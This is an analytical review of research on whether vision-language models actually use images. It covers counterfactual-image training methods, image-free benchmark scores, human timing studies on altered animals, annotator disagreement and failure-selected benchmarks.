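Xu and colleagues credit the covered pictures with a 32-point rise on *DocVQA*, but that rise only recovered most of the 40 points lost in supervised training on the original pictures. The last step brought clear gains over the untrained model, but it added two rewards at once, so the table can't show which reward produced them.

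A more direct test used 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence. With the evidence covered, the trained model declined to answer 64.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% and 33.1% for two other models trained to reason with images. It declined 61.4% of the time when the researchers replaced the whole picture, so the behavior carried over to an alteration not used in training. In both cases, though, the model still answered more than a third of the questions without the evidence.

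### Rewarding a model for needing the picture

In *CFPO*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) alter the image's representation inside the model instead of its pixels. At each layer, they find the parts of the image that get unusually high attention from the question's words, and replace the information from those parts with an average of the whole image. The model then makes its prediction again. Training rewards right answers and adds a bonus that grows with the difference between the two predictions. If the prediction stays the same, the model evidently didn't need those parts of the image.

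The paper reports relative gains of 3.17% and 6.25% over two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Average accuracy across ten benchmarks rose from 53.9% to 55.3% with one method and from 55.6% to 58.5% with the other. The second gain shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.8 without an extra term that keeps the model's replies varied. Yu and colleagues also compared settings on the same ten benchmarks, so choosing the best settings may have inflated the gains.

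*C-VQA*, one of the ten benchmarks, contains questions about imagined changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on it from 37.1% to 63.8%, and adding the bonus raised it only to 64.2%. With the other method, the bonus raised the score from 65.3% to 67.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training that didn't specifically encourage the model to use the picture.

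Two examples show what the bonus may have changed. When asked how many colours a rainbow flag would have without yellow, a model with ordinary training recalled a seven-colour flag and answered six. The *CFPO* model listed the six colours in the picture and answered five. But when asked how many pieces of pizza would remain if half were eaten, the *CFPO* model gave the right answer, two, after a muddled explanation that never established how many pieces there were. The bonus rewards a model for depending on the picture, whether or not its reasoning is correct.

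Ye and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training on altered pictures can teach a model to use the image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plots of labelled points, with questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Most plots were paired with an altered copy that had a different answer, for example because the lowest point had moved from −1 to 6. Accuracy on new, more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Earlier in training, when the model had gained more than 30 percentage points, a version trained on grey images had gained almost nothing. When each training picture had a caption containing the answer, the gain was nearly two-thirds smaller.

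The skill carried over to a separate test of finding named points, where pair accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8%, but scores on two tests in other visual formats changed by at most 5.3 points. Long training on ordinary geometry questions raised the 3-billion-parameter model's geometry accuracy from 17.5% to about 44% but lowered its pair accuracy at finding named points from 45.5% to about 41%. For *MetaphorStar*, an equivalent of the twin plots would be pairs of cartoons with a statement that is true of one and false of the other.

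## What can a wrong or right answer show about understanding?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same kinds of result. When a model answers questions about X-rays it never received, some blame the model and others blame the questions. When a model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, it may have missed the fifth leg, or it may have had good reason to discount the visual evidence. A single answer can't settle these disputes, but controlled comparisons can settle some of them, and they show that both the sceptics and the models' defenders usually overstate their case.

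### High scores without images

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the harshest view in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* (2026). He writes that when a model ranks first on a chest X-ray benchmark without being given any X-rays, "you know something is deeply wrong". He concludes that current systems are not artificial general intelligence, and he considers any humanoid robot that can't understand what it sees to be just a demo. He expects many jobs that need visual understanding, such as architecture and film editing, to be safe "until entirely new techniques are developed".

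The X-ray result is weak support for Marcus's view. The top-scoring model was a text-only one that Asadi and colleagues had trained on the benchmark's own practice questions, so its score shows a fault in the questions but doesn't show how well other models interpret images. Marcus also quotes the finding that leading models describe pictures they never received. This is better evidence for his view, because a reliable model would point out that the picture was missing, but it doesn't show what the same models do when they have a picture.

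Asadi and colleagues claim less than Marcus does. They conclude that current tests often can't distinguish visual understanding from skilful inference without the image, but they don't say that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. They add that a model's written reasoning can't show which one happened either, because it can be fluent, coherent and full of visual detail even when there was no image.

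Their data also contain some of the best evidence that models do use images. Their B-Clean filter left 428 *MMMU-Pro* questions that no model in the comparison had answered correctly without the image. Random guessing would score about 25% on these questions. With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8% (all 2025). The questions are university-level, so many of the right answers probably required some reasoning as well as seeing the image.

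After the same filter was applied to *MicroVQA*, the three models scored 15–23%, about what random guessing would produce. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar spread across ten sets of questions, where adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points. Any general claim that models do or don't use images will therefore be wrong about some tasks.

Other researchers offer more direct support for the view that models take in visual information. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues state their conclusion in their title, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, and Singla and colleagues showed that six open models lost nearly all their accuracy without images. Neither study involves metaphors or jokes, so the results don't show that a model can work out what a cartoon implies.

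Marcus also cites the work of Anh Totti Nguyen, who helped create *VLMBias*. Scores on that benchmark have risen considerably. In 2025, five leading models averaged 17% on its counting questions and 25% on its yes/no questions about altered pictures. In August 2026, *SABRE* reported 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In November, *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a 128-question version, on which Qwen3.8-27B scored 74.7%, Claude Haiku 5.5 62.8% and GPT-6 Luna 50.8%.

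The mix of questions may differ between these tests, and developers have had time to train models on similar pictures. If they did so, the new scores exaggerate how well the models would handle other surprises. But that would also mean that more of the usual training can reduce this weakness, which counts against Marcus's claim that progress needs entirely new techniques.

### Can "four legs" be the rational answer?

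One defence of the models is that an expectation is evidence too. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a rational observer should accept after looking at a picture:

*odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence*

Suppose the odds are 10,000 to 1 that a dog has four legs rather than five, and an observer sees something that would be 1,000 times more likely if the dog had five. The odds are still 10 to 1 in favour of four, a probability of about 91%. These numbers are illustrative, but in ordinary photographs an apparent fifth leg is usually a tail, a shadow or part of another dog. An observer who answered "four" would nearly always be right, but would fail a benchmark made up of exceptions.

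This defence works only when the visual evidence is weak. The question is about the dog in this picture, and an observer who can follow five separate legs up to the body has evidence far stronger than 10,000 to 1. The altered parts in *CounterCount* are fully visible, and people checked each one. The starting odds may be right for dogs in general, but they are doubtful here because people seldom ask how many legs a dog has unless something about it is unusual.

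Vo and colleagues showed the altered animals from *VLMBias* to 78 people for different lengths of time. Each person saw five altered animals and five ordinary ones:

| Viewing time | People | Altered, correct | Altered, usual number given | Ordinary, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 18 | 50.0% | 34.4% | 93.3% |
| 0.5 seconds | 16 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 second | 28 | 82.9% | 14.3% | 97.9% |
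| 2 seconds | 16 | 93.8% | 5.0% | 100% |

This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts. After a glance, people often defaulted to the usual number, but with a longer look the evidence outweighed the expectation. The five models from 2025 averaged 2.1% on the altered animals, although they had no limit on viewing time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Half of the pictures each person saw were altered, so after a few pictures a sensible participant would no longer start from odds of 10,000 to 1. The models received each question separately and could not adjust. Showing each person a single altered animal would make the comparison fairer.

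If a model's only problem is a strong expectation, weakening that expectation should produce the right answer. When Vo and colleagues warned two models about unusual animals, GPT-4.1 became far more accurate, which fits this explanation. The other model, o4-mini, mostly stopped giving the usual number but was still nearly always wrong, so it either got poor information from the image or couldn't use that information to count correctly.

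Relying on expectation is reasonable after a brief glance, but it is harder to defend when an unsure observer can look again. When o4-mini had tools for zooming and cropping, it used them on only 40% of the animal questions, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 0% to 3.3%.

The models' confidence on *VLMBias* is weak evidence that they are overconfident in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini rated their confidence at 91% on average and were right about 18% of the time. But a model whose confidence matched its accuracy on everyday pictures would look just as overconfident on a test that contains mostly exceptions.

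### When people disagree with the answer key

The number of legs in a picture has one right answer. The meaning of a painting may not, and some of the "errors" on image implication benchmarks could be reasonable interpretations that the annotators didn't choose. The human scores for *CII-Bench* give some idea of how often this happens. This table compares the three PhD students with the best model in each subject, all from 2024:

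| Subject | People, average | Best person | Best model | Gap to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 81.0% | 83.2% | 61.7% (Qwen2-VL-72B) | 19.3 |
| Society | 82.7% | 87.2% | 68.0% (Qwen2-VL-72B) | 14.7 |
| Politics | 87.7% | 89.5% | 79.2% (Qwen2-VL-72B) | 8.5 |
| Traditional culture | 65.9% | 66.7% | 59.9% (Qwen2-VL-72B) | 6.0 |
| Environment | 84.0% | 86.0% | 79.3% (GLM-4V) | 4.7 |
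| Art | 67.7% | 73.6% | 63.3% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 4.4 |

On art and traditional culture, the students disagreed with the official answers about a third of the time. Some of the questions make this easy to understand. In one, a distant island in an illustration could suggest a spiritual refuge, a hope that is still attainable, or unknown territory to explore, and all three are among the options. In another, a figure alone in the snow might be serenely detached from the world, lonely, or longing for home. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that subjective elements can lead to "varying interpretations".

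In these two subjects, then, a model's shortfall from 100% is mostly uninformative, and its shortfall from the human average is small. But ambiguity can't explain the results as a whole. The gap between models and people is largest in everyday life, where the students agreed with the answer key 81% of the time and the best model only 61.7%. If ambiguity were the main problem, models should have come closest to human scores on the questions that people found clear.

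Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation for the low human scores, which is that questions about traditional culture need specialist knowledge that people can also lack. If the students lacked knowledge, their wrong answers should be scattered across the options, whereas with a doubtful answer key they should often have chosen the same "wrong" option. The average and best scores show that all three students did about equally well on traditional culture, but not whether they missed the same questions or chose the same wrong options.

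Benchmark designers could show where people disagree by having several people answer every question independently, before any discussion and without seeing the key, and publishing how many chose each option. For *CII-Bench*, a third party reviewed serious disagreements between annotators. This probably improved the key, but the key doesn't show where those disagreements were.

Raw agreement also needs a correction for luck, such as Cohen's kappa:

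*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people choose the same option on 70% of six-option questions, and random choices would match 16.7% of the time, kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.64. Designers should report agreement between people separately from agreement with the answer key. If people agree with each other more than with the key, the key is probably wrong. Models' scores on the questions where nearly everybody agreed would then be much easier to interpret. On the other questions, a model could earn credit in proportion to the share of people who chose the same option.

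A majority vote, by contrast, hides disagreement. Yu and colleagues report that the majority of three people was right on 80.8–97.0% of questions, depending on the *MindEdit-Bench* task, and take this to confirm that people can solve all six tasks. That is a fair use of the figures, but if people's mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three reaches 80.8% when each person is right only about 72% of the time.

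### Tests built from failures

Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Blind-Spots-Bench*, collected their questions by looking for mistakes. In October 2025, they asked students on a graduate AI course to propose five questions each that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. From about 287 submissions they removed duplicates, questions that models solved easily and questions that were too hard for people. Of the 235 that remained, about 43 combine a picture with text and call for a written answer. Each model answered these four times:

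| Model | Average accuracy | Right at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 37.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 58.7% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 66.9% | 76.7% |

GPT-5 may still answer most easy questions about pictures correctly, despite its score. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 easy questions correctly, and a benchmark keeps only the 50 it missed. The model will score 0% on the benchmark if it makes the same mistakes every time, and about 95% if the mistakes were random slips. The score measures how persistent the failures are, so it can't be used to work out the model's accuracy on all 1,000 questions. Many of GPT-5's failures do seem persistent, since it got about half of the visual questions wrong in all four attempts.

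Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Santelmo and colleagues warn that the students were mainly trying to make two particular models fail, so the questions may target those models' weaknesses. Later models did not have their own mistakes selected, so part of the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 may have nothing to do with better vision. The standard errors are also 6 to 7 points. Because the benchmark has no human baseline, its claim that the questions are easy for people rests on the judgement of the students and researchers. *MMDT* has a similar selection problem, because its counterfactual questions were ones that other models had failed.

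Designers can also select for weakness by choosing a topic. Vo and colleagues chose counting for *VLMBias* partly because earlier work had found it hard for models. *SABRE* lists five scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash on benchmarks that test whether expectations or misleading pictures can fool a model. The lowest was 60.3%, on *VLMBias*, and the others ranged from 70.3% to 90.0%, so a sceptic and an enthusiast could each cite a score that supports their view.

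Tests built from models' failures are still useful. One reproducible mistake is enough to refute a claim that a model always answers a certain kind of question correctly, and a collection of mistakes shows developers what to fix. To estimate how often a model fails, researchers need a random sample of the questions people actually ask.

### From single answers to experiments on the model

A right answer about a cartoon can come from interpreting the drawing, from a cue in the options or from luck. *Mirage Probes* points out that the output alone doesn't show whether a model ignored the picture it was given. A wrong answer is just as ambiguous. Vo and colleagues tested Molmo-72B (2024), an open model that can mark objects before counting them. It scored 26.8% when the question began "How many" and 46.0% when it was told to "count" the same things, because the second wording more often led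 it to mark them. Some of its failures on the first wording therefore didn't come from a lack of ability. Repeating questions does little to resolve this ambiguity. Over five runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini gave their most common answer 93% of the time, which rules out random slips but doesn't identify the cause.

A pattern of errors can reveal more. When Sun and colleagues showed GPT-5 pictures with altered numbers of things, it gave the right answer 15.1% of the time, the expected answer 84.5% and any other answer 0.4%. Simple miscounting should have made some answers too high and others too low. About a third of the questions were yes/no, where the only clear wrong answer is the expected one. Even if GPT-5 got all of those wrong, the expected answer would still account for about 99% of its remaining errors. Expectation clearly shaped its answers, but the pattern can't show whether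 GPT-5 had detected the changes.

An intervention inside the model can provide better evidence about this, as the *BaseRSI* experiments did for Qwen3.8-27B. The model first proposed improvements to its own prompts based on its mistakes, and two survived testing: a finer view of the image and a step-by-step counting procedure. Zhang and colleagues then measured how each one changed the model's internal activations, and altered a small share of its weights to reproduce the effect without the extra prompt. These are the scores on the 128 *VLMBias* questions:

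| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.7% |
| Edited for a finer view | 78.4% |
| Edited for a finer view and the counting procedure | 91.1% |
| The same, with the procedure edit partly randomised | 75.8% and 77.9% |

The counting edit added 12.7 points, or about 16 questions, without giving the model visual detail beyond what the finer view already had. Randomised edits changed the same neurons by the same amount and added nothing, so disturbing the model was not enough to produce the gain. On those questions, the model must have had the visual information it needed but used it badly, a conclusion that wrong answers alone could not support, however many there were.

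This still doesn't prove that the edited model counts. The edits were based partly on other questions from the same benchmark, where the usual number is nearly always wrong, so the model may have learned only to avoid the usual number. Testing it on a mix of ordinary and altered animals would distinguish the two, because a model that had only learned to avoid the usual number would give wrong answers for ordinary animals, such as five legs for a normal dog.
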